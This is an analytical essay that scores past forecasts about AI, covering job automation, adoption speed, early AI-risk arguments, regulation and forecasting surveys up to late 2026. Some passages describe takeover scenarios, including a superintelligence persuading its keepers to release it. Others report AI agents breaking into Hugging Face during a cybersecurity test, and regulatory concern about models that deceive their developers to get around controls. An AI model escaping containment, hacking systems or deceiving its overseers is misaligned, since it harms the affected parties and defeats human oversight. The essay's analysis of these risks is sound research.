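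Regulators are approving AI for radiology gradually. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a chest X-ray program from DeepHealth, but only as a detection aid, according to Imaging Technology News. The program is built on a foundation model, a large model that can be adapted to many tasks. The FDA also gave "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but does not permit sale, to software that drafts chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). Europe has gone further. In September the German company Vara received a certificate for software that reports normal breast scans without a radiologist's review in 32 countries (Blake 2026, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*).

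The original forecast was still wrong, since its first deadline passed five years ago. But if models like Neuro-VL prove as good as radiologists in ordinary hospitals, the next delay to automatic reading in the US will probably come from regulatory clearance and insurance. As long as a doctor has to sign the report, hospitals must also keep training doctors. Wu (2026) explains why in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, arguing that nobody can safely delegate a task without knowing it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes.

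### What Frey and Osborne's 47% measured

In 2013, two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne, estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of computerisation over "perhaps a decade or two". Newspapers and consultants repeated the figure for years, often as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

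Frey and Osborne began with O*NET, a US government database that scores occupations on the skills and tasks they involve. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand according to whether state-of-the-art equipment could do all the tasks, given enough data. They then picked nine O*NET scores for what they expected to be hard to automate, covering dexterity and work in awkward spaces, originality and artistic skill, and social abilities such as negotiation and caring for others. They fitted a statistical model to the nine scores and the 70 labels, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable. Occupations above 0.7, which they classed as high risk, employed 47% of US workers.

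The figure counts everyone in an occupation that scores 0.71 and nobody in one that scores 0.69, so it is not the expected share of jobs lost. The model also scored the other 632 occupations by their similarity to the 70 the panel had judged, so if the panel misjudged what machines could do, those scores would carry the same error. Telemarketers scored 0.99. Physicians and surgeons, the group that includes radiologists, scored about 0.004, which placed radiologists among the country's least vulnerable workers, although Hinton later predicted that AI would replace them.

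Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They made a technical claim and deliberately left out institutional and adoption factors, including wages, regulation and political activism. Calling it a failed forecast of job losses is therefore partly a misreading, though the paper invites it by having "the future of employment" in its title and giving a period of a decade or two. That period is also too loose to score strictly, because the first decade ended in 2023 but the second runs to 2033.

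The technical claim also has problems, because two people with the same job title can have quite different tasks. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, 2016) used a survey of what individual workers do and estimated that 9% of US jobs were at high risk. Most workers in occupations that Frey and Osborne had classed as high risk also did some tasks that are hard to automate, such as working in groups or dealing with customers face to face.

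In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, published ten years after their 2013 paper, Frey and Osborne concluded that language models had weakened two of their three barriers to automation, creative and social work, mainly where people interact online. They considered jobs still protected if they required meeting people in person or handling objects in cluttered, changing places. The 2013 paper had thus underestimated how well machines would write and converse, which was a technical error about the form progress would take.

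Employment data partly support Frey and Osborne's 2013 approach. In an OECD study, *What Happened to Jobs at High Risk of Automation?*, Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez (2021) compared 21 countries between 2012 and 2019, using a later risk measure based on theirs. Employment rose in every country, by 18% in low-risk occupations and 6% in high-risk ones, so the ranking was somewhat informative even though no wave of job losses followed. In *Growth Trends for Selected Occupations Considered at Risk from Automation*, Michael Handel (2022) of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics examined jobs that commentators had called threatened and found little sign that losses were speeding up. Both studies end before language models came into wide use. Neither can establish why high-risk jobs grew more slowly, since trade and changes in what people buy affect the same occupations.

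### Dockworkers bargain over machines

The political resistance that Frey and Osborne set aside has held back automation at American ports. Automated cranes and driverless vehicles have moved containers in Rotterdam since the 1990s. In October 2024, members of the International Longshoremen's Association, the union for dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days, mainly over pay and automation. The six-year contract they ratified in February 2025 raises pay by 62%, bans fully automated terminals and equipment, and allows semi-automated cranes only with job guarantees.

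Anyone who forecast in 2020 that machines without operators would run the port of New York by 2028 made an institutional error, because the technology exists but the dockworkers' contract forbids it until September 2030. The West Coast offers a rough comparison. The dockworkers' union there accepted automation in its 2008 contract, and terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have since installed automated equipment. Most West Coast terminals still have not, so cost would probably have slowed the change in New York even if the contract had allowed it. McKinsey reported in *The Future of Automated Ports* (2018) that automated terminals had lower running costs but were less productive than conventional ones.

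### Is adoption slow where mistakes are dangerous?

Narayanan and Kapoor generalize from cases like radiology in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their argument rests on several premises, some better supported than others.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from the claim that organisations are slow to use complex AI where mistakes are costly, because nobody can foresee every condition it will meet. They had collected about 50 cases in which institutions use software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and most relied on statistical methods that are decades old. A newer tool from the medical records company Epic shows the danger of complex software. It was meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of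 cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do after suspecting sepsis. The radiology record also supports the premise. The 50 cases are weaker evidence, since institutions may keep old methods because complex ones predict people's lives hardly any better.

Their next premise is that regulators enforce this caution and will continue to do so. That is true of the FDA so far, but expecting it to continue is an institutional assumption. Governments can relax rules, and Vara's certificate is an early example of this.

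The premise about learning is stronger. A program can master chess in hours by playing itself, but a self-driving car learns partly on real roads, where each round of testing must be safe enough for the next to go ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the two decades it took to develop self-driving cars to this process. Slow progress in dangerous work therefore has partly technical causes and isn't only the result of officials being too cautious.

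They also argue that organisations change slowly even when safety is not a concern. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they rebuilt their factories around production lines. They think tests mislead forecasters because the tasks that are easiest to score are often the least important in a job. A high score on the bar exam, for example, shows little about whether a model can practise law. For these reasons, they forecast that the change will take decades.

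Software development is a hard test for the premise that organisations take decades to adopt new technology, because it has few regulatory barriers and the models are very good at it. Developers adopted AI faster. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport surveyed more than 300 of them, and most said they had moved from writing code to instructing AI agents. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that adoption has been exceptionally fast. *AI is Not Normal Technology* had predicted fast adoption, comparing AI with search engines, social media and smartphones, which all spread in years.

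The effects on output and jobs have been smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, cite research on 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. They argue that this is because developers must still decide what to build, check the result and take responsibility for it. Writing code had never taken most of their time. Someone who correctly predicted that AI would write most code, but inferred that companies would need few programmers, made the same kind of adoption error as Hinton.

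Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about jobs is less secure. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that US employment of software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that gap has lasted since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, it adds up to roughly a tenth of the profession by mid-2026. Some of those missing engineers may be working for themselves, which the study's data would not show. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that as AI takes over some decisions, people will move up to more valuable ones, and that this can continue without limit. That may be true, but it is hard to see what evidence would count against it before the jobs were gone.

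In office work more widely, the number of layoffs that companies attribute to AI is a poor guide to how much AI has replaced workers. New York State began asking companies in March 2025 whether AI had contributed to mass layoffs. By late May 2026, one company had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies have reasons not to report AI's role, so the true number is probably higher. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 2% said they had made large job cuts because of AI already in use, and 21% said they had made them in anticipation of it. The second group acted on a forecast, and if the software does less than they expect, they will have to hire again.

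Daily life has changed even less. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life". The historian Lee Vinsel describes its spread as thoroughly ordinary in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026).

As of late 2026, the argument holds up well for medicine. For software, it holds up better on jobs than on how quickly developers adopted AI. In July, Narayanan (2026) added a condition in *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying he expects the framework to hold "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI systems that improve themselves. The 2025 essay had rejected such sudden jumps outright, so someone scoring the forecasts would treat the 2025 version as unconditional and the 2026 version as conditional.

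## What early writing on AI risk assumed about governments and companies

Narayanan and Kapoor expect cautious institutions to slow AI down, but most of the people who first warned that AI might destroy humanity expected institutions to do very little. In their forecasts, a small group would build the dangerous machine, and governments and the public would notice too late or not at all.

### From the intelligence explosion to the missing fire alarm

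I. J. Good set out the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good*, an entry in an online list of failed predictions, quotes his mistaken technical forecast that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

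Good's assumptions about people are harder to find. He wrote that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine, so he wanted it built soon. He treated control as a condition, writing that people would never need to invent anything else provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". These passages refer to the people who build and control the machine only as "man" and "us", and don't mention rival companies or a regulator.

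Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute in California, warned that the same mechanism could be dangerous. In a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic book published in 2008, Yudkowsky (2006) reported that he could find no major works on the subject to cite.

Yudkowsky's technical claim was that an AI able to rewrite its own code might improve very suddenly. He compared it with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite in layers. The reaction died out while each fission triggered, on average, fewer than one more, and sustained itself once the average reached one. Similarly, if each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to an average of *k* more, and *k* is below one, a single improvement produces a total of 1/(1 − *k*), counting itself. Yudkowsky used the figures 0.9994 and 1.0006. At 0.9994,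 the total is about 1,700, and then progress stops. At 1.0006, the expected total has no limit. A project could therefore look unremarkable until shortly before it became overwhelmingly powerful.

In the same chapter he sorted ways to reduce the danger by how many people would have to cooperate. Passing a law takes a political movement, and he warned that building one takes decades and usually fails. If the first AI past the threshold determines the outcome, one careful team is enough, provided it gets there first. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars was hard but much easier than bringing about global political change. He allowed that AI might advance more slowly, and that legislation might then require researchers to publish their safety strategies, but he thought sharp jumps more likely.

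Yudkowsky feared that the AI field and the few people who funded work on global risks would not pay enough attention. But he expected regulators to be strict about medicine, and worried that they would refuse to approve experiments on raising human intelligence.

In June 2011 Eliezer Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, at the trading firm Jane Street. In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky uses a borrowed phrase, "brain in a box in a basement", for a scenario in which a small programming team combines published insights with some of its own and builds an AI in its basement that is clever enough to reprogram itself. He guessed that about ten more big insights were missing. He expected the first working prototype to run on a two-gigahertz processor, about the speed of his laptop, and to have a large advantage from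 the start.

He said he was "not very afraid of the government", meaning he did not expect it to build such a machine first. Governments had been bad at basic AI research, and he thought neither more staff nor more computers would solve the problem, though he added that this might change over the next few decades. The Singularity Institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs.

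Hanson thought the basement scenario possible but unlikely. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the debate and their earlier online exchanges. Hanson argued that even changes that sped up economic growth a hundredfold, such as farming and industry, gave the first movers only a modest lead, because others copied them and traded with them. Edinburgh, for example, industrialized early but did not take over the world. He also pointed to Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated the first mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it then lost most of its funding. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community.

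The audience at Jane Street favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, according to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a much wider public with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Don't worry about superintelligence*, a sceptical reply by Nicholas Agar, summarises the technical claim that an AI that repeatedly improves itself will soon become a superintelligence, which could wipe out humanity and might form the goal of doing so. Bostrom paid more attention to politics than Yudkowsky had. He argued that the political response would depend on the speed of the "takeoff", the transition from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Governments would have time to adapt to a takeoff that lasted decades, but if it lasted hours or days, perhaps nobody would notice until it was too late. He thought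 an explosive takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, an article named after Bostrom's book, understood Bostrom to want heavy regulation, with the work perhaps reserved for a few government-approved researchers. Bostrom was describing what he thought governments should do, and he was less hopeful about what people would do. The Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016) quotes him comparing humanity to "small children playing with a bomb". He also examined whether developers could keep a superintelligence isolated from the outside world, and worried that it would talk its human keepers into letting it out. In practice, companies chose to connect their models to the web and to users' email accounts because customers wanted it. Anyone who expected developers to start by isolating their systems made an institutional error, because they overestimated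 how cautious companies would be.

Yudkowsky's best-known forecast about public reaction came in a 2017 essay, in which he argued that AGI would have no "fire alarm". He began with a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. He argued that a fire alarm works because it lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicted that there would be no such shared signal before someone had a working AGI.

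Yudkowsky's argument was partly technical. He claimed that outsiders and even insiders can't tell how close a breakthrough is. Enrico Fermi, for example, was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but ran one three years later. Yudkowsky also made predictions about institutions. He expected experts to keep disagreeing until the end, and the heads of big AI groups to keep writing articles that mocked worries about AI risk.

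| Text | Technical claim | Who builds it | Who notices in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | A machine designs better machines; probably by 2000 | "Man" | Not discussed in the famous passages |
| Yudkowsky, 2006 | Self-improvement probably brings a sudden jump | One project, ideally a careful one | Few researchers or funders |
| Yudkowsky, 2011 | About ten insights are missing; the first prototype wins | A small private team | Nobody outside the team needs to |
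| Bostrom, 2014 | An explosive takeoff is likelier than a slow one | A private team or a state | Governments, if the takeoff is slow |
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | Nobody can see how near AGI is | Whoever has the best knowledge | Some people, but without agreement |

### Barnett's "inattentive humanity"

In late 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that many stories about AI risk share the unstated premise that society will miss the danger or do little about it unless a small group of insiders steps in. He called this the assumption of an "inattentive humanity" and thought that the events of that year had refuted it.

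In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in the training of the most powerful models. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined leading scientists in signing a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Two days later Britain opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed a declaration. Congress held hearings, and newspapers covered the subject frequently.

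Barnett was most impressed by the timing. AI still had tiny economic effects in 2023, so he expected much stricter rules once those effects were large. He thought that people often plan ahead and listen to experts, and that AI would improve visibly over years. His own worry was that legislators would act hastily and badly.

His charge fits Yudkowsky best. In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. The charge is less fair to Bostrom, who thought inattention would depend on how fast AI advanced. Other early writers had also discussed regulation. According to the reference page *Regulation and AI Risk*, Yampolskiy and Fox proposed in 2012 that review boards like those in medicine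 should vet AGI research, while McGinnis argued in 2010 that the government should not try to regulate it, partly because other nations might race ahead.

Barnett's clearest example came from a 2022 story by Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, about the next few decades. In the story, a medical AI hacks a large computing cluster, and the public forgets the incident as quickly as it would forget an oil spill. Stefan Schubert, who had named such expectations "sleepwalk bias" in 2016, replied that a new and poorly understood technology that grew stronger every year would alarm people far more.

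### Noticing and doing enough

Barnett's critics conceded part of his case. One wrote that much of the AI safety community had been wrong about how much regulation would come, and how soon. But they objected that governments could pay attention to AI risk without acting adequately on it. The Bletchley declaration was not binding and barely mentioned losing control of AI. Yudkowsky's standard is much stricter. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* quotes him as saying that he would consider his 2025 book a success only if it led to an effective international treaty shutting AI down. No government has come close to adopting such a treaty.

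This objection is right about the outcome, but it changes the forecast. In the basement scenario, the world does not know that there is anything to regulate. Someone who predicted that the world would not notice can't claim credit for predicting that it would notice and do too little. Yudkowsky had made both predictions by 2022, so a coder should enter them separately.

Critics also questioned whether the response had come "by default", as Barnett put it, since people worried about AI risk had lobbied hard for it. Later campaigns give the critics some support, because politicians responded after campaigners contacted them. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and that 112 backed its call for binding rules on superintelligence. Barnett answered that forecasting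 a world without campaigners is nearly worthless, because there will always be campaigners. He is right when it comes to scoring forecasts, since anyone who predicts that governments will not react has to allow for the people who will press them to.

Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay holds up better than Barnett allowed. It predicted that people would not agree that AGI was near, even if they paid attention to it. In late 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor still expect the effects of AI to take decades, while other well-informed people expect AGI within a year or two. But Yudkowsky was wrong to expect the leaders of AI companies to mock the danger. In 2023 they signed a statement warning about it, with some exceptions such as Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta.

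### What governments did next

Barnett expected the rules to tighten as AI grew more powerful, but the US federal government loosened them. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was signed. Barnett's reasons for optimism had not involved elections. *A political movement will save us from extinction*, a 2026 essay by the founder of a campaign group, says that Trump has since wavered on AI safety and that politics is not ready.

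Congress discussed AI at length but passed little legislation on it. *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?*, from the AI law research institute LawAI, counted more than 80 pieces of AI legislation proposed in the session that ended in January 2025. None became a general law on the safety of advanced AI.

States did more. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict bill in 2024 but signed a milder one in September 2025, and New York followed in December. The California law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. This is close to the rule Yudkowsky imagined in 2006 for a world where AI did not advance in sudden jumps. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ban on state AI laws, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

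The European Union went furthest, with an AI Act that LawAI calls the first comprehensive legal framework designed specifically to govern AI. Duties for the makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, took effect in August 2025. Three months later, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, by up to sixteen months.

Public opinion changed much less than policy. In 2023 YouGov polls that advocacy groups commissioned, 82% of Americans wanted to slow AI down. But AP-NORC also reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) that a majority still felt that way before the midterm elections. Public inattention is therefore a poor explanation for weak federal rules. Voters were worried throughout, but their worry seldom decided elections.

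In July 2026, in an event resembling Hobbhahn's story, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The public did not forget it within days. Outside investigators examined the agents' behaviour, and LawAI and the think tank CSIS have since held a discussion of recent failures to contain AI agents. *California sues OpenAI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state sued the company in November, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. Schubert's forecast has held up better than Hobbhahn's. Lawsuits are slow, however, and Congress had passed no law in response by early December.

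Two proposals show how widely the options for regulating AI differ. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court of an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). If Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) is right, the ban is an example of the careless rules Barnett fears.

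### Scoring Barnett's forecast

Unlike most of his opponents, Barnett attached a probability and a date to his forecast. He gave a 60% to 90% chance that the United States would adopt AI safety regulations before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. His examples included testing a model in a simulated environment, questioning it after altering its weights, and using a second model as a lie detector. If transformative AI arrived before 2035, he put the chance at 75% to 94%.

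The forecast's deadline is eight years away. If the rules arrive by then, its squared error will be 0.16 using the low end of its range (60%) or 0.01 using the high end (90%). If they don't, the error will be 0.36 or 0.81, respectively. Because the choice makes a large difference, a coder should settle on a single probability before the deadline, such as the midpoint of 75%.

The wording may cause more trouble than the range, because "sensible" is open to argument and "the United States" could mean the federal government or any state. California's law already requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this raises the risk of catastrophe. But it does not require them to look for deception, so it falls short of what Barnett described. The law still shows that legislators can take up a concern that seemed obscure in 2023. One of the people Barnett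 was arguing with had given a requirement for tests that work even on a deceptive AI as an example of a rule governments would never adopt.

His general picture of steady tightening has done worse so far. He expected too much response in federal policy, which was an institutional error. He was roughly right about the direction in the states and Europe, although both took smaller steps than speakers at the 2023 summits had promised.

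Yudkowsky has meanwhile come to rely on governments. In 2023 he called for an international ban under which states would track every advanced chip sold. In 2026 he published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. A reply, *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, says he sees strict, globally enforced regulation as the best and perhaps only hope, and asks how he expects to get it without a political movement. He had listed the difficulties of building such a movement twenty years earlier.

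### Did the institutional error follow from the technical one?

If a basement team had made the leap, the assumption of an inattentive public would have been correct, because governments can't regulate a project they have never heard of. Most of the institutional error in Yudkowsky's 2006 and 2011 forecasts therefore followed from the technical one. He expected a few insights to matter more than computers, but developers made progress largely by training bigger models on more data with more chips, which takes investors, power stations and paying customers. He once thought of a hundred million dollars as funding a whole project, but OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 cost more than that to train.

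The projects were large enough to be visible, and states could count the chips they used. Yudkowsky's plan to track chips would make no sense if a laptop were enough to build advanced AI.

The technical error does not seem to fully explain the low opinion of institutions in these forecasts. In Hobbhahn's story, AI improved in public, with one alarming incident after another, and he still expected the news to fade. Hanson rejected the basement scenario, but according to a participant in the discussion on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, he thought governments would be too stupid to notice that early AI or brain emulation was about to transform the world. Yudkowsky wrote about the fire alarm in 2017, when he could already see what he called a huge explosion of effort in machine learning. The low opinion of institutions was a separate assumption, perhaps one that came naturally to people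 who also distrusted governments on other subjects.

Companies also chose how visible to be. OpenAI put ChatGPT on the web for anyone to use in November 2022, and politicians took up the subject within months. If it had quietly sold the same model to a few banks instead, the public might have known little about it. Secrecy has since grown. OpenAI did not publish the size or design of GPT-4, and The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* observes that company heads who had openly said they were building superintelligence later stopped talking about it, without changing their research much. Yudkowsky's 2011 expectation that a leading project would keep its insights to itself was premature, but it looks more reasonable now.

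### Which technical claims have held up

Hanson described the industry better than Yudkowsky did. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky observed that AI projects wrote their own code and borrowed little from one another, much as species rarely exchange genes. He rejected a picture in which a large existing industry advanced through "incremental improvements leaking out of particular organizations". That picture fits the years since 2012 well. Researchers published their methods and moved between companies, and models that anyone can download now trail the best by some months. Hanson also said that a capable mind needs a great deal of "content", meaning knowledge and routines, more than it needs a few clever designs. Language models acquired their abilities by training on an enormous amount of text.

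Hanson also made large errors. He expected engineers to reach machine intelligence by scanning human brains and running copies of them as software, which nobody is close to doing. He also thought that future growth would be spread across the whole economy, but a handful of companies now build all the strongest models. These companies have thousands of employees, so they don't fit the idea of a small team building AI in a basement, but the industry is more concentrated than his comparison with Edinburgh suggested.

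Some of Yudkowsky's technical claims have held up. In 2006 he warned that researchers might build a powerful AI by accumulating methods that work, without a deep understanding of how the whole system functions. That fairly describes today's models, whose developers still can't fully explain how they arrive at an answer. He also retold the possibly apocryphal story of an army neural network that was meant to spot tanks but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. A pneumonia detector that learned to recognise hospitals is a documented case of the same fault.

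The claim about a sudden jump is still open. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of their research, so the loop that Good described has begun, though it still depends on people and expensive chips. Progress so far has come in visible steps, which is evidence against a jump from an obscure prototype. It is weaker evidence about what happens if AI takes over the research itself because, as in the reactor comparison, progress would be steady just below the threshold as well as far below it.

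## Forecasts of AI progress made since 2016

I. J. Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom seldom made forecasts that an outsider could check by a set date. Since 2016, survey organisers and forecasting groups have collected many forecasts with dates, numbers and sometimes probabilities, and people have begun to score them.

### The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach human level, and their median answer was 2056. It also asked in how many years each of 32 narrower tasks, such as writing a top-forty hit, would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible.

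In the survey, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could do it in under a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. This removed nearly all the institutional assumptions, because a loss of interest among companies could not make a forecast wrong.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the answers six and a half years later. Levermore estimated from the researchers' probabilities that they had expected about nine of the 32 milestones by then, and ten had happened. Their average squared error was 0.19, whereas someone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. Making every forecast timeline 1.5 times longer or shorter worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27, so the researchers had no strong bias towards early or late dates. They also had some idea of which abilities would come first, because shuffling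 the forecasts among the tasks worsened the score to 0.31. AI progressed faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics.

The result is encouraging, but it depends on the judgment of one person, Levermore, who thought the true number of milestones could be anywhere from 7 to 15. Labs may also have reached some milestones secretly, which would affect the score even though the survey excluded company decisions. Forecasts varied with the wording of the questions. Researchers asked when there would be a 50% chance of an AI top-forty hit said ten years, but when the survey asked for the chance within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%.

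### The 2025 forecasting survey

AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, analysed the answers in a post written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The sample therefore represents people worried about AI rather than the field as a whole.

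| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
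| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts for the five tests were good, except for a clear underestimate on Cybench. Part of that error was institutional. Many respondents thought companies would avoid reporting a high hacking score because it would attract scrutiny, but the companies were less cautious than these respondents expected.

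The most striking miss was an adoption error about revenue. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the gap. The bolder respondents expected revenue to triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the true figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, would have given only $19.2 billion.

Four more questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. These combined a technical claim with an institutional assumption, because OpenAI itself decides when to raise a rating. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. These three ratings all rose. The average squared error is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to support a firm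 conclusion. The error on chemical, biological and nuclear risks was mainly technical, because respondents doubted that models could meaningfully help non-experts.

Nobody could score the fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025 and the question had no provision for such a change.

### Almost everyone expected too little

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI, reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

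Todd joined a forecasting panel called LEAP in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year earlier. Most of the panel forecast lower scores than he did. The AI Digest respondents predicted the 2025 FrontierMath score almost exactly, so conclusions about what forecasters expected depend on which forecasters a survey recruits.

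Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts underestimated AI progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores grow. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. If it keeps gaining two points every six months, it will reach 10% after another 18 months, but if it keeps doubling, it will reach 32%.

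Forecasts about mathematics were the least accurate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a million-dollar prize each, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and producing original insight. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, had predicted such a breakthrough, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

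Superforecasters' revenue forecast was also too low. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

Todd graded his own forecasts, and the result favors him. In March 2025 he had argued that AGI might arrive by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. But his formal forecasts had numbers and dates, and he reports some bad misses. The review is limited because it covers only 18 months, all in a period of unusually fast progress.

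A different selection of forecasts gives almost the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is an anonymous site that grades what it considers the loudest public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked only one correct, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The other four all predicted progress too early. They were Hinton's forecast about radiologists and predictions that, in 2025, AI would write 90% of code, become smarter than any human and join the workforce as agents. The last three came from heads of AI companies, who gain customers and investors by promising early dates.

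### How *AI 2027* has fared on speed

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far exceeds human ability. They said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, and that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI but their median dates were somewhat later.

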